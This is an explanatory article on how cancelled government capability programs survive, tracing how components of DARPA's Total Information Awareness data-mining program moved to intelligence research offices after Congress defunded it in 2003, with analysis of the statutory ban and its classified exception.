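# What happens to a controversial AI capability program after it is publicly cancelled

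## What cancelling a program can and cannot end

A cancellation is a public decision to stop a surveillance, weapons or AI program, usually after people have objected to it. A legislature may withdraw the money, a court may forbid the work, a president may renounce it, or a company may take its product off the market. In 2003, for example, Congress defunded Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research effort to search very large collections of records for signs of terrorist plots.

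A program is a named and budgeted effort to build or run something. A capability is the practical ability to do that thing, such as searching millions of records for patterns, whichever agency or company holds it. Cancellation applies to the program, so each case requires finding out separately whether the capability also ended and, if it did not, who held it next and under what rules.

Political scientists who study how governments end their activities make a similar distinction. *What Happens after Program Termination?* (Krause, Yi and Feiock, 2014) summarizes Peter deLeon's 1978 scheme, in which a government can terminate a function, an organization, a policy or a program. Functions are the broadest and the hardest to end completely, while programs are the narrowest and the easiest. A government can therefore close an office while its function continues elsewhere, and the paper suggests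 that such cases may be "successions rather than real terminations".

### Money, people, tools, data and permission

A capability depends on money, people who know how to do the work, tools (code and hardware), data, and legal authority to use them. That authority is the statute, order or court approval under which an agency may collect data or act. Each of the five can survive a program's cancellation without the others.

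Money can outlast a cancelled program because Congress often gives agencies several years to commit it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, noted that agencies could still commit some funds from the 2023 appropriations act in fiscal year 2026 or later. An office that closed in 2024 could thus leave a balance that its parent agency could still spend on the same broad purpose, unless Congress took it back.

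A cancelled program's staff can continue their work elsewhere, as happened with the National Biological Service. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) recounts how Republicans promised in 1994 to abolish three science agencies of the Interior Department, including the Service and the US Geological Survey. The Survey survived, but the Service lost its independence, and most of its staff and functions moved to the Survey.

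A cancelled program's tools can still run somewhere else. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organizations abandon AI systems, gives the example of Uber, which suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued operations in Pittsburgh. The data a program uses may never have belonged to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2003 paper *Total Information Awareness Programs*, one test site for that program used records that intelligence agencies could already consult under existing law. Closing the site would not by itself have deleted those records.

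When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways and trucking, in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions, so the permission outlasted the agency. An official who announces that a program is over may be right about only one of these five things.

### Ended, transferred, substituted or revived

A capability has ended when nobody in the government or company concerned can still exercise it. The Bureau of Mines, another agency on the 1994 list, comes close to this because Congress eliminated the bureau, its personnel and, according to Lewis, "most of its functions".

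Transfer means the same work continues under a new sponsor, often with a new name. In the 1950s the Secretary of Agriculture, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had angered some members of Congress with its predictions of cotton prices. Benson moved its functions to two other services in the same department.

In a substitution, the organization gets the same result from another supplier, technique or legal power, without needing to move anything from the cancelled program. Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who build AI systems, and three of those who reported abandoning a project said that outsourcing was cheaper or easier. One of these projects was an in-house language model. Someone who followed only that project's staff and code would conclude that it had ended, though the organization may have gone on using a language model bought from outside.

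A revival is an open resumption after a period in which the capability did not exist. Malta stopped a video surveillance program called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. The gap in time separates a revival from a transfer, but outsiders can easily misjudge it, because work that seems to restart after ten years may have continued in secret throughout. One program can also split, with its staff going to a new sponsor while its data stays where it is and a contractor takes over the rest.

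### How Congress grants and withdraws money

Most of the cases are American, and many depend on how Congress funds programs. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) describes the two steps Congress uses for spending it decides each year. An authorization is a law that establishes or continues an agency or program and defines what it may do, but it does not itself provide funds. An appropriation is a law that lets the agency commit money and make payments from the Treasury.

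Congress can therefore act against a program by ending its authority or by refusing to fund it. Letting an authorization expire is the weaker method, because Congress can still fund a program whose authorization has lapsed. House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, require authorization to come before appropriation. When Congress funds a lapsed program, the appropriation "carries its own authorization", according to a GAO passage that Saturno quotes. Such funding is common. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations that had expired before the start of 2026, and linked 512 of them to $494 billion of appropriations for that year.

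Denying a program funding is more direct, but how much this stops depends on the wording of the law. Congress funds Pentagon research by account, and the statute usually does not name individual projects, which are listed in committee reports. In the 2003 budget, the Total Information Awareness System line was $10 million of the $137.5 million for all the projects of the office that ran it. Cutting only that line would have left more than 90% of the office's money in place.

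The president must disclose the total requested for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and much of the work of other agencies. The request for fiscal year 2027 was $81.9 billion, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said it would release no other classified budget figures for the program. The details go to the House and Senate intelligence committees in classified volumes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on intelligence budgets.

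The congressional intelligence committees' yearly authorization bill comes with a classified annex, which legislators may read but the public may not. A transparency newsletter and Robert Litt, the intelligence community's top lawyer, once disagreed about how far the annex is binding. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) printed Litt's objection and accepted it in *ODNI: Annexes to Intelligence Bills are not "Secret Law"*. The annex's schedule of amounts has the force of law. The rest, which explains the committees' views and gives the agencies directions, does not, but a committee staff member told FAS that the executive branch follows it.

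Secret legislative text can also affect which agency holds a capability. In 2013, President Obama suggested that the CIA's drone program could move to the Defense Department. Senator Dianne Feinstein then put a classified amendment into a spending bill to discourage the move, according to a Politico report cited in *A Growing Body of Secret Intelligence Law* (Aftergood, 2015). Someone reading the public law could not have known about the amendment.

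In principle, many people can read a classified annex. The Congressional Record's *Announcement Regarding Classified Schedule of Authorizations and Classified Annex* (2016) describes the House procedure for that year's bill. Any member could read the annex at the intelligence committee's offices, preferably by appointment, after signing a nondisclosure agreement and a secrecy oath, which senators do not take.

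The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes narrower access in practice. A House member may have two personal aides with security clearances, but neither may see the most tightly held intelligence, known as Sensitive Compartmented Information. The chair of the House intelligence committee, in consultation with the senior member of the minority party, decides whether members from outside the committee may see its classified holdings, and can offer them a briefing instead or turn them away. For some covert operations, the executive branch may inform only eight people: the party leaders of both chambers and the heads of the two intelligence committees.

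Even members who are allowed to read the annex often don't. *Psst, It's Classified. Don't Read It Before You Vote*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, cites a Boston Globe count of one such vote some years ago, in which only a dozen or so of the 327 House members who approved the bill had read its secret portions. Some members said they didn't read them because doing so would limit what they could say in debate.

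### Why the known cases mislead

The known cases are not a fair sample of cancelled capabilities, so they are a poor guide to how often such capabilities survive. Early research on government agencies had a similar problem. Herbert Kaufman used lists of agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973, and found that 27 of 421, about 6 percent, had gone by 1976. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 was on neither list. Lewis instead took every agency created between 1946 and 1997 and reported that 62 percent had been closed by the end of the period (the counts printed beside that figure, 251 of 426, give 59 percent). The two studies cover different years and different kinds of agency, so the selection method does not explain the whole gap, but it did lower Kaufman's figure.

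Even the higher figure, 62 percent, counts organizations, so it is not the share of capabilities that ended. Lewis treats an agency as terminated if it lost its name, its place in the government and its old function, even if the staff and some of the work continued elsewhere.

Secrecy also distorts the sample of known cases. Suppose governments cancel 100 programs, and the capability survives in secret in 30 of them and ends in the other 70. If journalists or courts expose 10 of the survivals and outsiders confirm 5 of the endings, the capability will have survived in two-thirds of the known cases but only 30 percent of all cases.

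| Invented example | Publicly settled | Never settled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived in secret | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Ended | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The true survival rate is 30 percent. A researcher who counts only the settled cases finds 10 survivals in 15, or 67 percent, while one who assumes that every unexposed program ended finds 10 in 100, or 10 percent.

The arithmetic generalizes. Let *s* be the true share of survivals, *e* the chance that a survival is exposed, and *c* the chance that an ending is confirmed. The settled cases then give an expected survival rate of

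*s·e* / (*s·e* + (1 − *s*)·*c*)

which equals *s* only when *e* and *c* are the same. In the example *e* is one in three and *c* is one in fourteen, so the estimate comes out far too high. The error can also run the other way. If outsiders could confirm half of the 70 endings, the settled cases would show 10 survivals in 45, or 22 percent, which is too low. The researcher who treats silence as an ending gets *s·e*, which is always too low unless every survival comes out. With no assumption at all about the 85 unsettled programs, the public record in the example shows only that the survival rate lies somewhere between 10 and 95 percent.

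### Evidence that could settle a case

Confirmed endings are scarce partly because it is much harder to rule out every place a capability could have gone than to prove with one good document that it survived. Chappidi and Singh also found that abandoned AI projects leave thin records, because they get fewer resources and less formal documentation than projects that go ahead.

When outsiders can observe an activity, they can measure it directly, whatever its label. Krause and colleagues did this for American cities that had left a network promoting local sustainability, using surveys from 2010 and 2014 to compare them with cities that had stayed in or never joined. Secret work can rarely be studied this way, so researchers rely on the traces it leaves.

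Budget lines are an obvious but weak way to tell whether a cancelled program has ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on classified funding found $89.9 billion in the Pentagon's 2025 request under lines for "classified programs", over a tenth of the total, and notes that there may be more classified funding without that label. The Department of the Air Force's share of the request included $45.1 billion in pass-through funding, which one body requests and another uses. A line that disappears from one agency's budget may therefore have moved to another's, under a heading that doesn't identify the program.

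Contracts are better evidence, because they tie a supplier to a task. A new agreement between the firm that built a cancelled system and a different agency, for the same work, is strong evidence of a transfer. The absence of a public contract is weaker evidence that no transfer happened, since agencies can classify contracts too. Staff moves show where the knowledge went, but an engineer who changes employer may also change subject, so these moves are the strongest evidence when a whole team moves together or its tools move with it.

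Only inspection can support a finding that something has ended, and only if the inspectors choose where to look and know what they are looking for. For classified American programs, the inspectors would be auditors or inspectors general with the right clearances. They could check one agency thoroughly and still miss a copy held by another agency, or miss a supplier selling the same service.

Declassified files can settle a case, though usually long afterwards. Congress can speed up their release by ordering a declassification review by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* describes another route. The House intelligence committee notifies the president that it wants to release something, the president has five days to object, and the committee may then take the matter to the full House. The classified annexes have stayed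 closed, and FAS reported that the public could not see them even decades after Congress produced them.

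## Total Information Awareness and the law that defunded it

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies to develop technology for the US military, then offers what works to other agencies. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, it opened an Information Awareness Office to apply computing to counterterrorism. The office's director, retired admiral John Poindexter, had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials sold arms to Iran to fund Nicaraguan rebels after Congress had barred such aid. Poindexter was convicted of five felonies in that affair, including lying to Congress, but an appeals court later overturned the convictions.

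Total Information Awareness (TIA) was the new office's central project, but some of the research was older. In an interview for CSO's *The Short Life, Public Execution and (Secret) Resurrection of Total Information Awareness* (2004), Poindexter traced that research to White House crisis planning in the 1980s and to Project Genoa, a DARPA effort that received $42 million between 1997 and 2002.

### What DARPA set out to build

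TIA rested on the idea that terrorists have to prepare and that their preparations leave records. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes how the finished system would work. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine possible attacks and list the transactions each would require, such as plane tickets to scout the target, payments for specialized training or purchases of bomb materials. Intelligence analysts would then search the databases open to their agencies for those patterns. Other software would translate foreign-language material and identify links between people, places and events. Analysts from several agencies would develop competing explanations in a shared online workspace and pass them to officials, who would consider how to respond.

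Separate projects were to supply the tools, and the TIA project itself was to combine those tools into a working prototype. The table lists the main projects, with DARPA's budgets in millions of dollars by fiscal year.

| Project | Purpose | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIA prototype | Join the tools into one network and test them with working analysts | 9.2 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Genoa II | Help analysts in different agencies build and compare explanations | 10.5 | 20.4 | 19.9 |
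| Genisys | Let users query many separate databases as if they were one | 7.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Genisys Privacy Protection | Control access to identities and detect misuse | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Find relationships in text and learn which patterns are suspicious | 16.6 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
| Human ID at a Distance | Recognize people up to 500 feet away by face, gait or iris | 11.1 | 4.3 | 0 |

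The Human ID budget line drops to zero in 2005, but DARPA planned to keep working on the subject. It wanted to start two new projects in 2004 based on ideas from Human ID, one on suspicious movements and the other on face recognition, at a combined $12.5 million that year. The Congressional Research Service put the whole office's 2004 request at $169.2 million.

Nobody knew whether the pattern searches would work. DARPA told Congress that it had only begun to test them for false alarms and had no results. The Congressional Research Service gave the example of a system that screens a million cases, 5,000 of them terrorists, and flags 30% of the terrorists and 30% of everyone else. Investigators would have to check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 cases for each terrorist found.

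The Service called these assumptions optimistic, but a system with those two rates does no better than picking cases at random. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent cases, investigators would check 11,450 cases, fewer than eight for each terrorist found. The number of terrorists matters just as much. Experts thought Al Qaeda had hundreds of members in the United States, not thousands. With 500 in the million, the system with the 1% rate would produce about 68 cases for each terrorist found. DARPA responded to such worries by saying it would tag a suspect only after several different checks.

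DARPA gave tools to users before the system was finished, so some of the tools and some people who knew how to use them were already outside the agency months before Congress closed the office. By May 2003, nine military and intelligence organizations, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, had agreed to join an experimental network on a classified system, with its main site at the Army's intelligence command. Analysts on the network were already working on data from Afghan detainees and on intelligence about Iraqi weapons. DARPA intended to leave its partners with working prototypes, with their documentation and source code.

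DARPA said that its tests used only invented data or intelligence that the government already held lawfully. Poindexter later described the real data as foreign and privacy as "not an issue". But the Congressional Research Service had reported that the lawfully held records at the Army site included information about US persons. The Department of Defense Inspector General's December audit, *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), criticized DARPA for skipping a privacy impact assessment but did not conclude that the agency had violated anyone's privacy. The law did not require the assessment for intelligence systems, but the auditors considered it good practice.

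### From the outcry to the ban

The New York Times reported on TIA in November 2002. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)* sets out the central objection, that law enforcement would get access to private data without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The ACLU quoted the conservative columnist William Safire, who called TIA a "super-snoop's dream". Poindexter told CSO that he had never planned a single central database and that DARPA would not have operated the system. He conceded that his office had presented it badly. In one diagram, the privacy filter was a small box that nobody had clearly explained.

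On February 7, 2003, the Pentagon set up two boards to oversee TIA. Congress still imposed its own restrictions the following week, through an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, to a large spending law. TIA would lose its funds unless the administration reported within 90 days on the program's costs, likely effectiveness and effects on privacy. The president could avoid the cutoff by certifying that a report was not practicable and that ending the research would endanger national security. The amendment also barred agencies from deploying TIA components, or transferring them to other agencies, without specific approval from Congress. It made exceptions for military operations overseas and for foreign intelligence on people who were not US persons.

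DARPA delivered its report on May 20, the deadline, and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. It said the old name had "created in some minds the impression" that the system would compile dossiers on US citizens. According to Government Executive's *Defense, Justice report on surveillance activities* (2003), Wyden saw nothing in DARPA's report to change his opinion that Congress needed to keep strong oversight of the program.

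By July, the House bill restricted the use of TIA, and the Senate bill cut off its funding. Both positions came before the scandal over FutureMAP, another project in Poindexter's office, so the scandal cannot explain why the Senate wanted to end TIA. But Wyden said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* that the scandal gave him an additional incentive to keep pressing.

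FutureMAP tested prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders give the event about a 30% chance. DARPA had requested only $3 million for the project in 2004. *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes the project's best-known part, a public market on eight Middle Eastern countries that Hanson helped design. Traders would predict, for example, political instability and how it might change if the United States moved its troops. The organizers had $50,000 to subsidize trading, so they limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. A hundred testers were due to start on September 1.

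A sample screen on the contractor's website included, faintly in the background, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On July 28 Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan attacked the project as a way to bet on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Hanson calls the accusation false and complains that nobody in Congress checked it with the team. But DARPA's May report had used the example of whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons within a year, so the senators had some grounds for their complaint, even if this market would have concentrated on broader trends.

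In DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), the agency's director cited technical challenges, such as whether adversaries could manipulate the prices, and acknowledged reconsidering them "in light of the recent concerns". Hanson's team had been running laboratory experiments on price manipulation from the start.

Prediction markets themselves soon recovered. Within two weeks, IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003) judged that they were "here to stay", and by the early 2010s US intelligence agencies were running an internal market and funding forecasting tournaments. In 2020 federal regulators approved Kalshi, a commercial exchange where the public can trade on political and economic events.

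The day after the cancellation, an official told reporters that Poindexter would resign, according to The Washington Times (2003). His resignation letter became public two weeks later. CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap* quotes his hope that Congress would "permit a continuation of at least the non-controversial parts". Poindexter also wrote that, in a recent test, tools for sharing intelligence had cut the time needed for an analysis to a tenth. Wyden and Dorgan still wanted the whole office closed, and Dorgan said in *Senators Want Poindexter's Shop Closed* (2003) that "the issue wasn't Poindexter."

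House and Senate negotiators reconciling the two bills adopted the Senate's position in September, and the Senate passed the resulting bill 95–0. "The lights are out," Wyden said. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported the same week that comparable data-mining research would continue elsewhere in the government.

### Section 8131, clause by clause

The ban is Section 8131 of the 2004 defense appropriations act. Its text and the conferees' explanation appear in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Clause (a) barred the government from committing money to TIA from "this or any other Act", so another department could not pay for it from its own budget. Because the clause restricted only spending, it did not require anyone to delete software or take it back from the agencies testing it, or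 stop researchers from doing similar work in another job.

Clause (c) defines the forbidden program broadly, covering TIA under both its names, "any successor program" that any part of the federal government funds, and the individual components that DARPA developed. An agency could not escape the ban just by renaming the work or taking it over from DARPA. But the section does not define "successor" and assigns nobody to decide whether a new project is one.

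Clause (a) also exempts from the ban a program of "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which the classified annex describes and the National Foreign Intelligence Program (now the National Intelligence Program) funds. That phrase could cover much of TIA. For instance, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery was an analysis tool, and Genoa II was a collaboration tool. Congress also gave such work a legal basis with the words "hereby authorized". Only people with access to the annex could know which tools Congress meant. If the annex described a direct successor to TIA, the ban would not apply to it, despite the broad definition in clause (c).

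Clause (b) let agencies use the excepted tools only for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence "conducted wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". Agencies could therefore use the tools for foreign intelligence inside the United States if all the targets were noncitizens, including permanent residents. Other surveillance law generally protects permanent residents alongside citizens. Those protections still applied, since the activity had to be lawful, but Section 8131 added nothing to them. In Wyden's summary, the government would not spy on law-abiding Americans on American soil.

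The limit in clause (b) does not cover research, and it applies only to money provided for these tools. On a literal reading, an agency could use that money to build a tool and then deploy it with money from another account. Clause (a) might still forbid this, but only if the agency's project counted as a successor to TIA.

The ban was also probably not permanent, although Government Executive reported that it was. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* described Congress as defunding TIA through 2004. This fits the usual rule that a restriction in an annual appropriations act lasts for that fiscal year unless Congress uses a word such as "hereafter", and Section 8131 contains no such word.

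In their explanatory statement, the conferees ordered DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately and allowed it to continue only four of the office's research efforts: early detection of disease outbreaks from biological attacks, two wargaming projects, and a group of speech and translation projects. The conferees found that these were "not components of TIA for the purposes of section 8131". This was more a legal definition than a description of the research. The Inspector General counted three of the four as original parts of TIA, and DARPA had planned to pass prototypes from both wargaming projects to the TIA network for testing.

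IEEE Spectrum added up the 2004 budget requests for the surviving projects and got $51.2 million, about 30% of the request for the whole office. The public could not tell how much more of the work the classified annex paid for.

### The House alternative

The House text, Section 8124, appears in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), from July 8. It let DARPA continue the research. But once a component was ready for use, no agency could deploy it or transfer it to another agency until the Secretary of Defense had described to Congress the component, its intended use and the data it would draw on, and Congress had passed a law specifically authorizing and funding that use. The section exempted the same foreign uses as clause (b) of the final law.

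Intelligence agencies would therefore have had almost the same freedom to use the tools abroad under either text. The rule on transfers is less clear. The exceptions in Section 8124 mention deployment and implementation but not transfer, so on a strict reading DARPA would have needed a new law before handing a finished component to the NSA, even for foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service had read the similar rule of February 2003 as exempting transfers for those purposes too, and the administration would probably have preferred that looser reading.

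### Which text would have constrained the capability more

Supporters of a full ban could argue that a rule on deployment comes too late. Once a tool works, an agency needs only one favorable vote in Congress to use it at home, and Congress might well grant that in the weeks after an attack. An unfinished tool is not as readily available. In *Wyden, Dorgan Continue Call for Closure of "Terrorism Information Awareness" Program* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2003), the two senators called TIA "the biggest spying and surveillance overreach in America's history" and asked Congress to defund all of it.

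The House text also depended on a clear line between research and use, which TIA did not have. DARPA's schedule for 2003 to 2005 included applying the system "using real-world data and real users to solve real-world problems". Analysts could have kept doing this for years as an experiment without anyone declaring the system deployed. Section 8124 also had no clause covering successors, so an agency that rebuilt a component from scratch could have argued that the rule did not apply.

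The House text would have kept the work where outsiders could see it. DARPA published the names, purposes and budgets of TIA's components, though some experimental details were secret. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed the end of Poindexter's office as a first step, but told IEEE Spectrum that it did not eliminate the government's data-mining initiatives: "It drives them underground." By 2004 Poindexter said that parts of TIA had moved to the classified annex. He had an interest in portraying the ban as a mistake, but the published text of the exception is consistent with his account.

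The ban also ended research into protecting privacy. CBS News' *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed* (2004), an Associated Press report, describes two such projects that lost their funding while data-mining research continued. Poindexter compared the ban to refusing to develop M16 rifles because criminals might use them. That comparison misses the critics' point, since they were worried about what the government itself would do. In 2004 the Pentagon's outside advisory committee also favored using the technology under legal safeguards, according to American City & County's *Panel Urges New Protection On Federal "Data Mining"*.

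The ban was clearly tougher on DARPA than the House text. DARPA lost projects that accounted for about $118 million of the 2004 request, and the House text would not have stopped any of that spending. But the House text would probably have done more to restrict the capability across the whole government. Agencies would have had to return to Congress before using a component on Americans' records, and the research would have stayed in DARPA's published budget in the meantime. The final law defined what it banned more broadly, but its secret exception served the intelligence agencies, which were the most likely to want the tools and in some cases already had them.

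Congress could have combined the House and Senate versions by extending the House rule on deployment and transfer to cover successor programs, and by naming any exceptions in the public text. Experiments on real data would still have been a problem, because neither chamber's wording clearly treated them as use.

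## What continued after Total Information Awareness was defunded

By the end of 2003, parts of TIA had a new sponsor, the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA). ARDA paid companies and universities for research that US intelligence agencies might use, much as DARPA did for the military. CIA director George Tenet had founded it in 1998. It had a secret budget and was based at the headquarters of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications. ARDA had only eight technologists, but outside companies and universities had built TIA's tools, so it could take over a project by paying the people already working on it.

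### The first reports, in 2004

Five months after the ban, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004), an Associated Press article, reported that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices. People who knew the contracts said these included some of the 18 projects in Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, the part of TIA that looked for hidden relationships and suspicious patterns. Congressional officials would not say which ones. Some of this research had little to do with surveillance. David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts, who ran one of the 18 projects, used the Internet Movie Database to develop software that predicted whether a film would gross more than $2 million in its opening weekend.

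ARDA also had its own similar program, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, which Congress left alone. In September 2002, ARDA had awarded $64 million in contracts for it, covering three and a half years. That is about $18 million a year, slightly more than DARPA's 2003 budget for link discovery. The contracts went to more than a dozen companies and university researchers, at least six of whom also worked on TIA. Because the contracts predated the ban by a year, the program was not a transfer from DARPA, although in Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), former officials described it as a spin-off of Poindexter's work. Even if nothing had moved from DARPA, the government would have had another team working on the same problem.

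Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Sniffen that the action in Congress looked "like a shell game" and that practically identical work was continuing. His claim was too sweeping, because some contractors did lose their funding. The president of Cycorp, an AI company in Texas, said the closure of Poindexter's office had left the company with an "enormous seven-figure deficit".

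A week after Sniffen's story, The Washington Times (2004) reported that the Defense Department said it had not shared the data-mining technology it researched for TIA. That claim is hard to reconcile with what came out later. It may have been true in a narrow sense, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department and contractors could take the technology to a new sponsor.

### Basketball and Topsail

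In February 2006, the reporter Shane Harris revealed the names of the transferred projects (National Journal, 2006). Two of TIA's most important parts had gone to ARDA: the prototype that joined the tools together, and Genoa II, which helped teams of analysts anticipate attacks. ARDA had also taken over the experimental network where agencies tested the tools.

| Name under DARPA | Name under ARDA | Later history |
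|---|---|---|
| TIA prototype | Basketball | Had funding until at least September 2004 |
| Genoa II | Topsail | Received $3.7 million in October 2005; close to cancellation by February 2006 |
| TIA experimental network | Research Development and Experimental Collaboration (RDEC) | Still in use in June 2006 |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Not public | Some of its 18 projects survived in February 2004 |
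| Genisys Privacy Protection | None | Ended in late 2003 |

Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm in Virginia, had received the $19 million prototype contract in late 2002. Brian Sharkey, an executive there, had helped Poindexter sell the idea of TIA to the Pentagon after the September 11 attacks. After the ban, Sharkey emailed subcontractors that a new sponsor would let them "continue much of our previous work" under the name Basketball. Another employee reminded staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

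Harris also found a public Defense Department list of research agreements from fiscal year 2004. It described Basketball as a "prototype system for early warning and decision-making", and the full description matched the TIA prototype's 2002 contract papers word for word. Together with the emails, this match is about the strongest evidence of a transfer possible without an official admission. The evidence that ARDA was the new sponsor comes partly from unnamed sources, but according to the same list, a research center that ARDA ran jointly with the firm's parent company, SAIC, was testing the system.

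Unnamed intelligence sources confirmed that Genoa II had been renamed Topsail. The government's announcement of the October 2005 Topsail award, also to SAIC, repeated the standard description of Genoa II almost word for word. Two weeks before Harris's article, Newsweek had cited two officials as saying that the core of TIA survived as Topsail, in a passage that SourceWatch reproduces. But the Air Force laboratory that administered Topsail's contracts told Harris that the program was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds", a little over two years after its move to ARDA.

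The RDEC network continued under ARDA. By August 2003 it had 23 sites and 320 users, and by December 2004 the NSA alone had at least 15 connections. ARDA kept to DARPA's schedule of experiments and continued to name them after winds. Lewis Shepherd, an official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Government Executive on the record that analysts used RDEC to run keyword searches across many streams of data. The agencies supplied their own intelligence to the network, including, in 2003, interrogation reports from Guantanamo Bay, and they kept those records after Congress defunded DARPA's program.

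### What Congress had allowed

Section 8131, the 2003 ban, made an exception for counterterrorism tools described in its classified annex. *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Technology Review article in which people who had seen the annex said that it preserved money for TIA's components if they moved to other agencies. The day after Harris's article appeared, a copy was going around a mailing list under the heading "secretly funded in defiance of Congress", which was wrong about most of the funding.

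The legality of the prototype, Basketball, is harder to judge because its purpose was to combine the parts into a whole. It was legal if the annex covered it, but otherwise it looks very much like the "successor program" that Congress had forbidden.

At a public intelligence committee hearing in February 2006, Senator Wyden asked whether Poindexter's TIA projects had moved to other agencies. Director of National Intelligence John Negroponte and FBI Director Robert Mueller said they didn't know. Negroponte's deputy Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when the projects moved there, offered to answer in closed session. Wyden may already have known the answer and wanted it on the public record.

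### The missing link to domestic eavesdropping

None of the documents showed the NSA using TIA's tools for its warrantless eavesdropping on people inside the United States, as Harris acknowledged in his article. Readers connected the two because the article came out during a political fight over the eavesdropping.

The case for a connection between TIA and the NSA's eavesdropping rests on what former officials thought likely. Robert Popp, who had been Poindexter's deputy, told Government Executive that it "certainly seems plausible" that tools like TIA's could help with the eavesdropping, but he did not know whether the NSA had used them that way. Tom Armour, who had managed Genoa II, said that ARDA was interested in technology for analyzing large amounts of phone and email traffic.

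There is also some evidence against the idea that the NSA's eavesdropping relied on TIA. Two former officials said the NSA had tried TIA's tools on its own, apparently without telling Poindexter's staff, and one of them said the tools crashed under the volume of data. The NSA could have improved them later. But President Bush had approved the eavesdropping in October 2001, three months before DARPA opened Poindexter's office, so the eavesdropping did not grow out of TIA.

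TIA's components survived in a research office that was housed at the NSA's headquarters but served all the intelligence agencies. *Big Brother Will Be Watching America* (2026), a University of Chicago master's thesis, argues that they lived on in the NSA's own classified programs, and that surveillance became less visible, more privatized and harder to resist after the ban. There is good evidence that the research was transferred, but little evidence that it made the NSA's later surveillance possible.

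### From ARDA to Tangram

In 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) took over ARDA and renamed it the Disruptive Technology Office (DTO). At the end of 2007 the DTO became part of the new Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA).

Tangram, TIA's clearest known descendant, began under the Disruptive Technology Office. It was a project to combine many methods of detecting terrorists into one system that would run continuously and choose the best method for each set of data. Government Executive's *Agency explores new tool to connect intelligence dots* (2006) reported that the government had just awarded three contracts for Tangram, worth almost $12 million. Two of the firms had been principal contractors on TIA, and the third had worked on TIA's predecessor, Project Genoa. The government's description of Tangram for bidders listed several TIA projects,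 under their new names, as the research it would build on.

In *Total Information Awareness Is Back*, the security writer Bruce Schneier treated Tangram as TIA under a new name and called the program classified, but the document describing it was unclassified and came from a public contracting website. ODNI (2006) sent a letter to National Journal, which had first published the article on Tangram, disputing several points. ODNI said that Tangram's budget was a fraction of the $49 million reported, that the system would not have access to Americans' private communications and financial records, and that no testing had taken place. But in the article, an ODNI civil liberties official had described what data the tests were using, so the office contradicted itself at least on testing.

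The bidders' document describes how badly the existing methods worked. If analysts already knew one member of a terrorist group, software could often find the rest through their contacts, but this "guilt by association" approach failed without a known suspect. Researchers also could not reliably distinguish normal behavior from terrorist planning. Popp said the TIA team had avoided trying to define normal behavior because "it was too hard", and had looked for specific warning signs instead.

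Three years after the ban, the government's own researchers did not think it could yet pick unknown terrorists out of a mass of ordinary records, the capability that had most alarmed TIA's critics. An attempt to build that capability had survived, along with tools that analysts found useful for sharing intelligence and tracing contacts.

According to ODNI's *Data Mining Report* of March 2009, Tangram ran "elementary experiments" in fiscal year 2008 and then ended, with no further research planned. In its report for 2010, ODNI listed no programs that met the legal definition of data mining. That definition covers searches for patterns that suggest terrorism or crime, but not searches that start from a known suspect and look for associates. ODNI's reports also leave out the NSA and other agencies, which report separately. The reports therefore document only the end of one line of research in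 one office. Agencies could keep using the more successful contact-tracing tools without listing them there.

### The loss of privacy research

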